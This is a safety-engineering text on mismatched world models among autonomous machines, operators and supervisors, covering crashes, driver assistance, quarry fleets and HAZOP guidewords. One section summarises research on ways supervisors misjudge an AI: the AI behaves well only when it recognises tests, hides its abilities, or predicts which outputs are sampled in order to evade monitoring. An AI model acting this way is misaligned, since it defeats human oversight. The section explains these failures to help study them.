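Tests can share errors with each other and with the design. Tolker-Nielsen reports that Schiaparelli's two main test facilities, a landing simulator and a bench with real electronics, both used parachute models that left out sideways movement and changes in the canopy's area as it inflated. According to the inquiry, the changes in area alone could explain the unexpected rotation. After the crash, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory simulated the parachute's opening with its own, more detailed model. In many of the runs, the lander rotated too fast for the instrument to measure.

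## Mismatches with operators and other machines

Most autonomous systems share their work with a driver, a remote supervisor or other machines, each with its own model of the situation. A machine whose own model passes every check can still be in danger because one of these other models differs from it. Schiaparelli was an exception, since a radio signal from Mars takes minutes to arrive and nobody on Earth could have corrected the lander's altitude estimate in time.

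### Who is in control?

Consider a car that can keep itself in its lane, and the single fact "the automation is in control". The fact is either true or false, the car's model may have it right or wrong, and so may the driver. That gives eight combinations:

| Automation in control? | Car's model | Driver's belief | What can happen | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The car steers and the driver supervises | No |
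| Yes | Yes | No | The driver steers too, against the car | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | The car steers but gives no warning when it reaches its limits | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | The car steers and nobody supervises it | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Nobody steers, and no warning sounds | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | The driver steers, but the car may suddenly join in | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | Nobody steers | Yes |
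| No | No | No | The driver steers | No |

The second-to-last row is the classic case of mode confusion, in which the system has switched itself off and the driver has not noticed. Hall and Silva (2006), in *A conceptual model for the analysis of mishaps in human-operated safety-critical systems*, attribute mode confusion to a difference between the machine's actual mode and the mode the operator thinks it is in. The car's model is correct here, as the flight computer's was in the earlier example of the unnoticed descent mode.

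Comparing the car's model with the driver's catches four of the six dangerous combinations. It misses the two in which car and driver share a false belief. For instance, if the cable to the steering motor has come loose, the software may keep sending commands while the dashboard shows the system as active. Only measuring the steering would reveal the fault. An analyst would usually record these two cases on a worksheet as stale models or missing context, since they are not mismatches.

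Adding a remote supervisor doubles the table to 16 rows, and adding a second yes-or-no fact to the original table expands it to 64. Analysts can therefore use the table for only a few facts, and one of them should be who is in control.

Two parties can also interpret a command differently. Hall and Silva cite the airliner accident near Cali, Colombia, in which a pilot following the flight charts typed "R" into the flight computer to fly to a point called Rozo. In the computer's database, "R" stood for Romeo, so the aircraft turned the wrong way.

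Hall and Silva also compare the facts with the designer's expectations, which helps to explain an accident in December 2001. Soldiers were using a GPS device to give a bomber the position of a target. When they replaced the device's dead battery, it restarted with its own position as the target. The soldiers did not realise this, and the bomb killed several of them. Hall and Silva trace the soldiers' false belief to the designer, who had not expected the device to start up with those coordinates. They suggest making users re-enter the target after every battery change, checking for targets too close to the device, and showing the target on a map.

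### Beliefs about beliefs

A driver and a car's designers can also make wrong assumptions about each other's part in avoiding a hazard. Suppose a car with lane-keeping and automatic braking approaches a dark object on the road at night. The driver glimpses a shape but doesn't brake, because there is no warning and the driver concludes that the car has detected the object and classified it as harmless. The car doesn't brake either, because its radar picks up an echo too weak to justify braking on its own. Its designers set a high threshold for braking because they assumed that a driver with both hands on the wheel would see any real obstacle.

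Let O stand for "there is an obstacle", and write D(O) if the driver is sure of it and C(O) if the car's model contains it. Here D(O) and C(O) are both false, so the two models agree. The mismatch lies one level up:

- The driver believes C(O), which is false.
- The car's design assumes D(O), which is also false.

Even if both parties had clearly detected the object, each could have left the braking to the other. A worksheet that covers shared control therefore needs one entry for what each party expects the other to know and another for what each expects the other to do.

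### The Tu-204 landing in Moscow

On 29 December 2012, a Tupolev Tu-204 of the Russian airline Red Wings ran off the end of a runway at Vnukovo airport in Moscow. Five people died. As at Warsaw 19 years earlier, the aircraft had landed in a crosswind, and its systems did not register that it was on the ground.

In Leveson's account of the accident in *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, the pilots knew they had landed and believed that the thrust reversers were deploying as usual. With limited runway left, they commanded high engine power to stop sooner. But the software still registered the aircraft as in the air and had ignored the command to deploy the reversers, so the extra power pushed the aircraft forwards.

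| Fact | Truth | Aircraft's systems | Pilots, according to Leveson |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft has landed | Yes | No | Yes |
| The reversers have deployed | No | No | Yes |

Each side was right about one fact, but the two errors together were worse than either one alone. If the pilots had known that the reversers were closed, they would have had no reason to ask for more power.

The official account, the Interstate Aviation Committee's *TU-204 RA-64047 29.12.2012* (2013), is more complicated. The aircraft came in too fast and touched down softly at about 230 kilometres an hour, left wheels first, about 950 metres along a 3,060-metre runway. The switches on the main landing gear needed a load of about 5.5 tonnes on each leg, and the two legs did not compress at the same time. As a result, the reversers and the spoilers, the wing panels that reduce lift after landing, stayed closed.

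About three seconds after touchdown, the crew moved the reverser lever to maximum in one motion, and the engines ran up to about 90% in forward thrust. Two seconds later the flight engineer reported that the reversers had not deployed, so at least one crew member had the correct belief early on. But the lever stayed at maximum for about eight seconds in total, while the aircraft accelerated to 240 kilometres an hour. The captain may not have taken in the report, or may have expected the reversers to open late. In either case, writing that "the crew believed" something would obscure a possible mismatch between crew members. Five seconds after the crew gave up on reverse thrust, the flight engineer called for it again, and they tried again with the same result.

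The acceleration also helped keep the systems' model wrong. At a given angle to the airflow, a wing's lift grows with the square of its speed, so an aircraft at 240 kilometres an hour has about 37% more lift than at 205, the speed to which this one had slowed. The extra lift left less weight on the wheels, so the switches were even less likely to register the landing. The aircraft left the runway 32 seconds after touchdown. On the rough ground beyond, both legs compressed and the spoilers opened, but the aircraft hit the side of a ravine at about 190 kilometres an hour.

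To stop from 230 kilometres an hour (63.9 metres per second) in the 2,110 metres of runway that remained at touchdown, the aircraft needed an average deceleration of only

63.9² / (2 × 2,110) ≈ 0.97 metres per second squared

FlightGlobal reports a test in which the manufacturer's pilots repeated the faulty use of the reversers in a newer version of the aircraft. At 230 kilometres an hour they opened the spoilers by hand and braked, and stopped on the runway. The test suggests that a crew with the right beliefs could have saved the aircraft, but it is weak evidence of how a surprised crew would have coped, because these pilots knew exactly what was wrong.

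Unlike at Warsaw, some of the equipment was also faulty. The flight manual told pilots to pause at low reverse and check that the reversers had moved. A lock should have stopped the lever from going further until they had, but it was out of adjustment on both engines. The committee names this as a cause, along with the crew's actions. AeroInside's *Red Wings T204 at Moscow on Dec 29th 2012* reports that the Russian regulator ordered airlines to check these locks in January 2013. A working lock protects the aircraft whatever the pilots believe, and a lever that won't move also warns the pilot pulling it that the reversers haven't moved.

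A derived safety requirement could also apply to the engines rather than the lock: "The engines shall not exceed idle thrust while the lever is in the reverse range and the reversers are closed." This would remove the danger even if the crew's belief about whether the aircraft had landed still differed from the state registered by its systems.

### Driver and car

Car makers have long relied on the driver as a safeguard. When they rate a hazard's controllability under ISO 26262, they assume the driver is paying attention and already driving.

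*An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety* (Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid, 2020) revises an older diagram of car and driver to cover shared control. The revised model divides driving into three levels. Strategy covers choices such as the route, manoeuvring covers tasks that last a few seconds, such as negotiating a junction, and control covers moment-to-moment steering and braking. The driver and the car can each act at any level, and each has senses or sensors, a model of the surroundings, and a way of comparing that model with new information. An analyst can therefore look for differences between driver and car at every level.

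Monkhouse and colleagues go through 26 groups of driving tasks. For each, they record who does the task, who monitors it and who could notice a danger and act in time. The answer can be the driver, the car or both. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed or a set distance from the vehicle ahead, takes over following other vehicles, but the driver still has to help monitor that task.

Their example is a vehicle that cuts in from the next lane. The cruise control does not react until the vehicle is well into the car's own lane, whereas an attentive driver can see it starting to drift across. Suppose that it is 20 metres ahead and travelling 6 metres per second slower. To match its speed before the gap closes, the car must slow by at least

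6² / (2 × 20) = 0.9 metres per second squared

If the car reacts two seconds later, the gap has shrunk to 8 metres and the figure is 2.25. The driver can avoid the problem by cancelling the cruise control early, but a driver who assumes the car has also detected the vehicle may wait until the car needs more braking than the cruise control can command.

Automation also gives drivers new tasks, two of which Monkhouse and colleagues call "Use Automation Appropriately" and "Monitor Automation". Both depend on the driver's mental model of the system, which comes mostly from experience and may not transfer to another car. They found from Audi's marketing material that the Q2 and the Q7 both offered a traffic jam assistant, but only the Q7's could follow a queue of traffic around a stranded vehicle. A driver who had learned to trust the system in a Q7 might expect a Q2 to do the same.

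A traffic jam assistant also leaves the driver with little to do. Monkhouse and colleagues cite research suggesting that drivers who have stopped steering respond more slowly when they have to take over, and may then steer too sharply. At 65 kilometres an hour, the upper limit in their example, a driver who needs four seconds to work out what is happening travels 72 metres in that time.

Their model cannot represent such delays, and they say it will miss some causes of hazards until it can. The model also came without a method for applying it. Monkhouse (2022) supplies one in *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes* and tries it on several systems, including a highly automated vehicle that she analysed with engineers from Oxbotica, a self-driving software company. She considers the method a proof of concept that still needs testing in ordinary product development.

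### Supervising a fleet from a distance

A driverless car has no driver to take over, but it may have a supervisor in an office. *Safety Hazard Identification for Autonomous Driving Systems Fleet Operations* (Correa-Jullian, McCullough and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical fleet in which supervisors can send a car to a destination, give it points to drive through, or tell it to stop in a safe state, but cannot steer or brake. The car's software handles the driving, and a passenger can request an emergency stop.

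The supervisor's picture of the street is always slightly out of date. Suppose a car has stopped in front of roadworks and sends a request for help. If the video takes half a second to arrive and the supervisor takes five and a half seconds to choose a route, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second will have moved more than 8 metres. The car therefore has to check the route against its own latest model of the street before it moves.

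A supervisor may step in because the car's model is wrong. For example, the car may have stopped for a plastic bag that its software classified as a rock. The supervisor cannot help if the car always acts on its own model, but a car that always follows the supervisor may drive into a pedestrian. A compromise is to let the supervisor override one specific entry in the model, such as the rock, while the car continues to check for everything else.

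The fleet operator may also be a separate company from the cars' developer, and Correa-Jullian and colleagues note that it may set narrower limits on where the cars can operate. If it bans a flooded district but the new limit does not reach every car, the supervisor may wrongly believe that a car will refuse to go there. Correa-Jullian and colleagues found no clear approach to dividing responsibility for safety among fleet operators, developers, manufacturers and regulators.

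### Machines that depend on each other

Automated quarries have the same problem with more machines. *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA* (Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat) describes a site where driverless haulers carry rock between two crushers, alongside a wheel loader and an excavator. A central site management system assigns missions and keeps the machines apart.

Ul Muram and colleagues applied guidewords such as "late", "no" and "incorrect" to the messages between machines. The table below simplifies four of the results and adds the mismatch that each could produce:

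| What goes wrong | Resulting mismatch | Possible consequence | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loader's position arrives late | The hauler's model has the loader where it used to be | The hauler gets too close | Short-range roadside radio |
| The loader's position never arrives | The site system has a position that the hauler lacks | Injury, or an unfinished mission | Priority rules for messages |
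| The hauler receives the wrong path | The manager expects a different route | The hauler enters an area where people work | A more efficient network protocol |
| The mission goes to the wrong hauler | The manager expects one machine to move, but another does | Injury or damage | A more efficient network protocol |

The last two remedies do not fit the causes well. Ul Muram and colleagues list a wrong command from a person as one cause of each failure, and a more efficient network would still deliver the wrong command. Showing the manager the chosen hauler and its path before it moves would address the error more directly.

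They then drew fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of events that could cause it. The branches for injuries to people included communication failures, missed obstacles and bad weather. They judged communication failure the most vulnerable point, but the published trees contain no probabilities to support a ranking.

In Baumgart and Punnekkat, in *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, a remote operator takes over one hauler from the fleet control system at a similar quarry. The operator asks for control, fleet control grants it, and a further message tells the hauler to obey the operator. Suppose that this last message gets lost:

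| Party | Who controls the hauler, according to its model |
|---|---|
| Fleet control | The remote operator |
| Remote operator | The remote operator |
| Hauler | Fleet control |

If someone walks in front of the hauler, the operator will press stop and nothing will happen. If three parties each believe that one of two possible controllers is in control, there are eight combinations of belief, and the parties all agree in only two.

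Baumgart and Punnekkat analysed this handover with STPA and found 15 potentially unsafe commands in a first session. They warn that examining commands one at a time can miss dangerous combinations, and that the method does not check whether the machines share a consistent view of the site. They propose adding Petri nets, which are diagrams of states and the events that change them. Searching these diagrams can reveal inconsistent combinations and deadlocks, in which two machines wait for each other indefinitely.

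Safety guidance often omits this analysis. The guidance by Hawkins and colleagues covers how a single autonomous system interacts with the people and machines around it, but does not explicitly consider the extra safety implications of several systems working together. A quarry could therefore have a sound safety case for each hauler but none for the handover. Someone has to be responsible for analysing the whole site, and the manufacturer of one machine can rarely do this.

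### A supervisor's picture of an AI

People who supervise AI systems also need to know what those systems are trying to do and how capable they are. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, describe six ways in which a supervisor's model of an AI can be wrong:

| The supervisor believes | In fact | Danger |
|---|---|---|
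| The training rewarded the intended goal | It rewarded a slightly different one | The difference appears only in use |
| The AI pursues the goal that the training rewarded | It learned another goal that looked the same in tests | It acts on the other goal in use |
| Good test results prove that the AI is safe | The AI recognised the tests and behaved well for them | It behaves differently when detection is unlikely |
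| The AI is less capable than it is | New abilities emerged, or the AI hid them in tests | The safeguards are too weak |
| The AI is more capable than it is | The task is beyond it | People rely on it where it fails |
| The AI is still working in familiar conditions | Conditions have changed, and it copes badly | The safety procedures no longer apply |

Supervisors who underestimate an AI's abilities need stronger safeguards, while those who overestimate them need to give it easier work or check its output more closely. A supervisor can make both mistakes about the same system, for example by trusting its medical advice too much while underestimating its ability to get around a security control.

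Barrett and colleagues illustrate their approach with an invented case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to flag bomb threats in chat messages. Human supervisors check samples of its decisions. If the people making threats adopt new code words, the agent may start to miss them, and the supervisors may not notice. Suppose that one in 2,000 unflagged conversations contains a threat and the supervisors read 200 of them. The chance that they find even one missed threat is

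1 − (1 − 1/2,000)²⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

An agent that could predict which conversations the supervisors would read could make the chance smaller still.

The supervisors can also be wrong. In another version of the case, the agent finds patterns that reveal threats better than the supervisors' list of terms does. The supervisors see that it has stopped flagging some of those terms and force it to flag them again, which makes the monitoring worse. From the samples alone, they may be unable to tell whether the agent has improved or begun to fail. They would need an independent record of real threats to compare with both methods. The case includes such information from other sources, but it may arrive only after an attack.

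Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and formal procedures for managing changes, so that a supervisor's model does not go out of date unnoticed. An assessment of an AI could have a version number and a date, and expire whenever the developer updates the AI or its users give it a new kind of work. Barrett and colleagues call their list of causes preliminary. It covers human supervisors of one system in operation and leaves out interactions among several AI agents.

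### Displays, confirmations and clocks

Most remedies for mismatches make one party's model visible to the other. Monkhouse and colleagues, Ul Muram and colleagues, and Barrett and colleagues did not measure how well their suggestions work, so the case for these suggestions is based mainly on how the failures arise.

A useful display shows what is in the machine's model as well as what the operator has asked for. The position of the Tu-204's lever showed only that the crew wanted reverse thrust. A car dashboard that shows each vehicle the software has detected would let the driver notice that the one cutting in is missing. But a display cannot correct an error that is in both the machine's model and the operator's, and somebody has to look at it and act. The Tu-204's flight engineer had the right information within two seconds, but nobody moved the lever.

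The usual remedy for mismatches at handover is to confirm that the other party has taken control. If the traffic jam assistant that Monkhouse and colleagues describe cannot confirm that the driver has taken over, it switches on the hazard lights and stops the car in its lane.

Confirmation over a radio link is harder because it can get lost too. Suppose one message in 100 is lost. If fleet control releases a hauler as soon as it tells the operator to take over, one handover in 100 leaves nobody in control. If fleet control waits for a reply, a lost instruction does no harm because fleet control keeps the hauler. But in about one handover in 100 the reply will be lost, and fleet control and the operator will both believe they are in control. Further confirmations do not solve this, since whoever sends the last message never learns whether it arrived.

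Designers can, however, choose the less dangerous error. Having two controllers try to command the hauler is usually safer than having none, provided that the hauler accepts commands from only one at a time and shows both which one it is. It should also stop if it receives no signal from that controller for a set time.

Shared timestamps let a machine work out how old another machine's information is, but only if the two machines' clocks agree. Suppose a hauler rejects any position more than 2 seconds old, and the loader's clock is 2 seconds ahead of the hauler's. A position that is really 3 seconds old will appear to be 1 second old, and the hauler will accept it. If the loader is moving at 4 metres per second, it will be 12 metres from where the hauler's model places it.

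Machines can set their clocks by GPS, which the quarry's haulers already use to find their position. A loader that loses the signal then loses both its position and the reference for its clock. The clock will stay accurate for a while, so each message should include the time the clock was last synchronised, and the hauler should keep a greater distance as more time passes since then.

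## Turning the categories into HAZOP guidewords

Accident investigators can work out which belief was wrong, but a team studying a new design has no accident to examine. In a HAZOP, the team instead uses guidewords to think of ways the internal model could be wrong. Chemical engineers wrote the original guidewords for liquids and gases, and other engineers have since adapted them to software and perception. Even the newer lists fit some of the four categories of failure better than others.

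### From pipes to software

The classical list has eleven guidewords: "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse", "other than", "early", "late", "before" and "after". In an oil pipe, "as well as" might suggest water in the oil, and "other than" might suggest another liquid instead of oil.

Some of these words mean little when a program sends a single number to a display. *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* (Pumfrey, 1999) describes a method for computer systems with a shorter list, called Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD). SHARD treats each transmission of data as a service that should deliver a particular value at a particular time. Its five guidewords are "omission" (nothing arrives), "commission" (something arrives when nothing should), "early", "late" and "value" (the data are wrong).

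Pumfrey first tried to make the guidewords more exact by drawing up a table that gave each one a specific meaning for every type of data and every way of sending it. A team of five then tried the table on an aircraft's test and maintenance system. They kept finding cases that it did not fit, and each time they changed it, they had to go back over finished pages. After two days they had agreed on the analysis of seven data flows. Unfamiliar diagrams and the complexity of the system also slowed them down. The team said they would have preferred a few broad words, and Pumfrey concluded that guidewords are most useful for starting discussions.

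His early lists also separated wrong values that a program could detect from those it could not. The team found this confusing, because an error may be detectable in principle even though nothing in the proposed design detects it. Pumfrey later merged the two into "value" and moved detection to its own column of the worksheet.

### From software to perception

Molloy and McDermid returned to the classical HAZOP guidewords because a camera image contains far more than the simple values SHARD was designed for. They kept nine of the eleven guidewords and gave them new meanings. They dropped "before" and "after" because planning depends on what is in the scene, regardless of the order in which the software found it. They added "intermittent" for an object that the software detects, misses and detects again, or whose label keeps changing.

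One of their examples of "more" is an aircraft system for detecting the yellow lines on a taxiway that also detected the joins between the concrete slabs. They use the accident in Tempe to illustrate both "intermittent" and "late". For "late", they write that the Uber software identified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact. The software actually classified her as a bicycle at that point, but the example still works because it first predicted a collision only then.

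The July 2026 edition of the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues recommends HAZOP for early designs, before engineers have chosen specific components. It warns teams to watch for subtle deviations in perception, reinterprets five of the classical guidewords, and suggests adding "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible". The second addition applies to information and brings back something close to Pumfrey's undetectable value.

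The table compares the lists. The SHARD column gives the nearest equivalent, since the words do not correspond exactly.

| Classical guideword | Nearest in SHARD | Molloy and McDermid | Hawkins and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Omission | A relevant object missed | No new meaning given |
| More | Value | Several objects too many | Several objects detected where there is one |
| Less | Value | Several objects missed | Fewer objects detected than are present |
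| As well as | Commission | An object reported that is not there | An extra area marked as navigable |
| Part of | Omission or value | An object missed | Only part of an object detected |
| Reverse | Value | Wrong sign, such as approaching instead of receding | No new meaning given |
| Other than | Value | Wrong label | Wrong label |
| Early | Early | Object identified earlier than necessary | No new meaning given |
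| Late | Late | Object identified too late for safe behaviour | No new meaning given |
| Before, after | Early, late | Dropped | No new meaning given |
| (new) | Omission, if repeated | Intermittent | Intermittent |
| (new) | Value | None | Erroneous but credible |

The two York documents define "part of" differently. Hawkins and colleagues' definition would prompt a team to imagine a robotaxi that tracks only the front half of a bus, as the Cruise car did. Molloy and McDermid use it to mean much the same as "no", so a team following their definition might never consider that failure. A team therefore has to write down its own definitions before it starts and keep them with the worksheet for later readers.

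### Two rows of a worksheet

A car with adaptive cruise control is following another vehicle on a motorway at 30 metres per second. A radar measures the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the cruise control is set to keep a gap of 60 metres. The driver remains responsible for emergency braking.

The guideword "more" gives the deviation "the distance in the model is greater than the true distance". One possible cause is a radar signal that passes under the vehicle ahead and bounces back from the one in front of it. Suppose that the model has 60 metres when the true gap is 40. If the vehicle ahead brakes hard, and the driver brakes equally hard 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by

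30 × 1.5 = 45 metres

The car would stop 15 metres short of the vehicle ahead if the true gap were 60 metres, but it hits that vehicle if the gap is only 40 metres. The model can therefore overstate the distance by at most 15 metres, and a requirement to keep the overstatement within 10 metres leaves a 5-metre margin.

"Late" gives the deviation "the distance reaches the model late". Suppose the car is closing on a lorry at 10 metres per second, and an overloaded data link delays each measurement by 1.2 seconds. The distance in the model is then 12 metres too large, which exceeds the first requirement's 10-metre limit. If the cruise control has to handle closing speeds of up to 20 metres per second, that limit corresponds to a delay of half a second.

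| Column | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Adaptive cruise control | Adaptive cruise control |
| Parameter | Distance to the vehicle ahead | Distance to the vehicle ahead |
| Guideword | More | Late |
| Deviation | The model has 60 metres; the true distance is 40 | The model has 60 metres; the true distance is now 48 |
| Category | Missing context (nearest vehicle not detected) | Stale model |
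| Hazard | The vehicle ahead is 40 metres away, and the car holds its speed | The lorry is 48 metres away and slower, and the car holds its speed |
| Situation | Motorway, steady traffic at 30 metres per second | Motorway, closing at 10 metres per second |
| Consequences | Rear-end collision if the vehicle ahead brakes hard | Late braking; possible rear-end collision |
| Causes | Radar signal returns from the next vehicle along | Overloaded data link |
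| Derived safety requirement | At 30 metres per second, the model shall not overstate the distance by more than 10 metres | If the newest distance is more than 0.5 seconds old, the car shall alert the driver and begin to slow |

The first requirement is a limit on error. Molloy and McDermid treat a similar entry, for the speed of the vehicle ahead, in the same way. They add that such limits help suppliers make parts at a reasonable price, because suppliers then know how accurate a radar has to be.

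The second requirement, like a time-out on a camera, cannot catch a frozen sensor, because a radar that keeps repeating the same 60-metre reading can still send each one on time.

### How well the guidewords fit the categories

"Late" describes when information arrives, whereas a stale value has already arrived and is no longer true. Pumfrey encountered this difference in how programs share data. In some designs, the receiving program waits for each new item, so a late item delays it. In others, the sender leaves the latest value in a shared store, and the receiver takes whatever is there. A late update then has no visible effect, because the receiver carries on with the old value. Pumfrey's early table translated "late" as "old data" for these stores.

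He also traced how one deviation turns into another. If one function stops producing data (an omission), the next may read the old value from the store and calculate a result that is mathematically correct but no longer describes the world. The omission has become a value error, and an analyst who looks only at the last step would see no sign of missing data.

Even "old data" implies that an update was due. The survey drone's operator entered the ground pressure once in the morning, as the procedure required. No message was late or missing, so nothing departed from the design intent until the weather changed. Analysts use a HAZOP to find departures from intent, but here the intent itself was inadequate.

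The other categories fit unevenly too:

| Category | Closest guidewords | What they tend to find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context | No, less, part of | An undetected object of a kind the model can represent | A kind of fact for which the model has no entry |
| Stale model or wrong prediction | Late, intermittent, other than | Overdue updates, changing labels, wrong predicted paths | A value that arrived on time and has since become false |
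| Inconsistency | Erroneous but credible | An error in one of the two beliefs | Two believable values that cannot both be true |
| Model mismatch | No, late, other than (applied to messages) | Lost, delayed or misdirected messages | Two parties who interpret the same message differently |

Missing context is hard to find because a guideword has to be applied to a parameter the team has already listed. A team that lists pedestrians, lanes and signs but omits road grip can apply "no" to the first three, but will never apply any guideword to road grip.

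Inconsistencies and mismatches are relations between two items, but most guidewords apply to one item at a time. Suppose a car's radar puts the vehicle ahead at 60 metres and its camera puts it at 45. A team might apply "more" to the radar distance and "less" to the camera distance. It would then write two rows, each requiring a more accurate sensor, but neither row would cover what the car should do when the distances differ.

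The existing lists can reach these failures indirectly, as when "more", applied to the drone's altitude, led to the old ground pressure. A good team may need no further help, but this route depends on somebody remembering that pressure settings go out of date, and guidewords are meant to reduce that dependence.

### New words or new items

One extra guideword, "outdated", would probably be enough for stale models. It could mean that a value was correct when the system obtained it but no longer is when the system uses it. When the team applies it to the ground pressure, a speed limit from a map or the last known position of a hidden pedestrian, it leads them to ask how quickly each one changes. It also covers the frozen radar.

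A team could add "contradictory" for inconsistencies in the same way. The trouble is that "the distance is contradictory" is incomplete, because the team still has to find whatever contradicts it. The alternative is to make the relation itself the item under study. The item could be "agreement between the radar distance and the camera distance", and the team would state an intent for it: the two agree to within 5 metres, or the car acts on the shorter one. The ordinary guidewords then work:

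| Guideword | Deviation | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| No | The software never compares the distances | Compare them before each use |
| Late | The comparison finishes after the car has decided whether to brake | A time limit for the comparison |
| Other than | The software reports agreement although the distances differ | Check that both belong to the same vehicle |
| Intermittent | The result keeps changing between agreement and disagreement | Keep acting on the shorter distance for a set time |

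The same approach works for mismatches. If the item is "agreement between driver and car about whether the cruise control is on", "late" could mean that the driver notices several seconds after the cruise control has switched off. "Other than" could mean that the driver has mistaken another dashboard symbol for the cruise control symbol. A relation can also cover more than two items, such as two successive distances and a closing speed.

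The number of relations grows quickly, though. A model with 20 entries has 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 possible pairs, so ten guidewords produce 200 combinations for single entries and another 1,900 for pairs. Most pairs do not matter. The outside temperature, for example, cannot contradict the colour of a traffic light. A team could consider only pairs whose entries describe the same thing or are used together in one decision, which might leave a dozen pairs.

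Published work has at least one word for a mismatch, "paradox". It is an entry in a failure analysis of a search-and-rescue robot, described in *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014). An operator sends the robot somewhere, and the robot's obstacle avoidance stops it from going. The operator may have misjudged the scene, or a faulty sensor may have put an obstacle in the robot's model. An analyst can use the label to record the conflict without deciding which is wrong. The study also found a false assumption about people. The designers had assumed that a rescuer would know what size of rubble the robot could grip, but a tired rescuer might hand it a piece of the wrong size.

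### Learned software

Some of a machine's wrong beliefs originate in the data and settings its developers used to train it. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) propose a method called HILLS that extends HAZOP to training. They hold a separate HAZOP at each of three levels: the whole machine, the development of its learned software, and the layers inside the neural network.

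The test case was an underwater robot that uses a camera and an object detector to find its dock. The analysis covered eleven parts of the system: three at the level of the whole machine, six in the development and operation of the learned software, and two inside the network. At the whole-machine level, "no action" led to an erratic path, because a robot that does nothing drifts with the current. One cause was a brief loss of camera data, and one remedy was a second guidance system that uses sound. At the development level, people had mislabelled the training pictures, and this "wrong label" failure led to poor predictions. Inside the network, unsuitable settings caused "wrong extracting", which led to wrong outputs.

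Qi and colleagues redefine "more", "less" and "part of" for data and add five words:

- "Wrong" applies to settings and values.
- "Invalid" applies to data that may conflict with another component.
- "Incomplete" applies to values with something missing.
- "Perturbed" applies to data that an attacker has altered.
- "Incapable" applies to data that nobody can label.

"Invalid" comes closest to a guideword for inconsistency. "Incapable" can reveal missing context, since a picture that fits none of the labels may show a kind of object that the designers left out. But one worksheet entry gives "information conflict/lag" as a single cause, although conflict and lag belong to different categories and need different remedies. Its remedy, keeping the greatest safe distance when uncertain, could help with either, but an engineer could not tell from it which one to fix.

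Linking the three levels proved difficult. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for the same guideword on different levels. For example, "no localisation" in the learned software might explain "no action" by the robot. They admit that the choice of guideword is subjective, and that this works only if the analysts happen to choose matching words. They also sketch a network of probabilities connecting causes, threats and remedies, but the probabilities are only illustrative. The trial shows that a team can carry out the method, but it does not show how many extra dangers the new levels reveal, because there was no conventional HAZOP of the same robot for comparison.

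### People and robots

Messages and handovers are easier to study if the team has a written account of who does what. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, bases this account on the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams in software engineering. One kind of diagram describes a task and the conditions that must hold before, during and after it. Another shows the messages between person and robot in order, including physical ones such as a push on a handle. A third shows the robot's modes and what makes it switch between them.

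The first example is a robotic walking frame that helps elderly patients stand up. This task has nine conditions, such as "the robot is in front of the patient", and applying six guidewords to each gives 54 possible deviations. For example, if "no" is applied to the condition above, the patient could try to stand while the frame is in the wrong place, and fall.

Another condition is that the battery has enough charge for the patient to stand up and sit down again. Guiochet's worksheet covers both ways the robot can be wrong about this. Under the guideword "no", the charge is too low but the robot starts anyway, and it may stop halfway and let the patient fall. The remedy is to calculate the maximum power consumption in advance and use the lowest plausible estimate of the charge. Under "other than", the charge is sufficient but the robot "thinks otherwise" and does not start, which confuses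 the patient but does no harm. The two rows distinguish the robot's belief about the charge from the actual charge, although the method has no column for either.

Guiochet reports figures for three projects: a factory robot with an arm (PHRIENDS), the walking frame (MIRAS) and a later factory robot that moves among workers (SAPHARI). The totals below combine the diagrams of tasks and messages:

| | PHRIENDS | MIRAS | SAPHARI |
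|---|---|---|---|
| Deviations considered | 1,694 | 993 | 2,520 |
| Deviations with a meaningful interpretation | 768 | 297 | 152 |
| Of these, with a safety recommendation | 394 | 157 | 86 |
| Hazards | 21 | 16 | 28 |

In each project, one analyst did most of the work in less than half a month, and experts then checked the results. The share of deviations with a meaningful interpretation fell from 45% to 6% across the three projects. The reason for the fall is unclear from these figures because the robots, diagrams and analysts all differed.

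Some guidewords produced meaningful interpretations far more often than others. In PHRIENDS, the analyst applied "other than" to conditions 95 times and found a meaningful interpretation every time. "Late", which here meant that the robot checked a condition too late to match its surroundings, had a meaningful interpretation in only 3 of 39 cases. Analysts who rely on "late" to find stale models may therefore miss some, although the PHRIENDS analyst may have already found the same problems with "no" or "other than".

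For the walking frame, Guiochet compared the results with an earlier workshop in which a safety analyst and robot experts had looked for hazards without the diagrams. The workshop found 6 hazards, while HAZOP-UML found those and 10 more. One new hazard was that the robot might get in the way of medical staff during an emergency. Analyzing the mode diagram meant considering another 215 deviations and added no hazards, but it did produce new recommendations.

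The comparison supports working from diagrams, because they made the analyst go through every planned use of the robot. It does not isolate the effect of the guidewords, since the workshop differed in other ways. Guiochet also notes that the diagrams leave out conditions such as light level, which can change both a deviation and its consequences.

### Encounters outside the task

A diagram of a robot's tasks includes only the people and objects that have a part in them. Dogramadzi and colleagues argue that much of what an autonomous robot has to deal with may be unrelated to its task. They noticed this while planning a robot waiter that would take a drink order, fetch the drink and deliver it. They broke this job into steps and applied SHARD's guidewords. "Omission" at the delivery step, for example, means the customer gets no drink. But no step includes a toddler crawling between the tables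 or a handbag on the floor, so the guidewords do not help identify these hazards.

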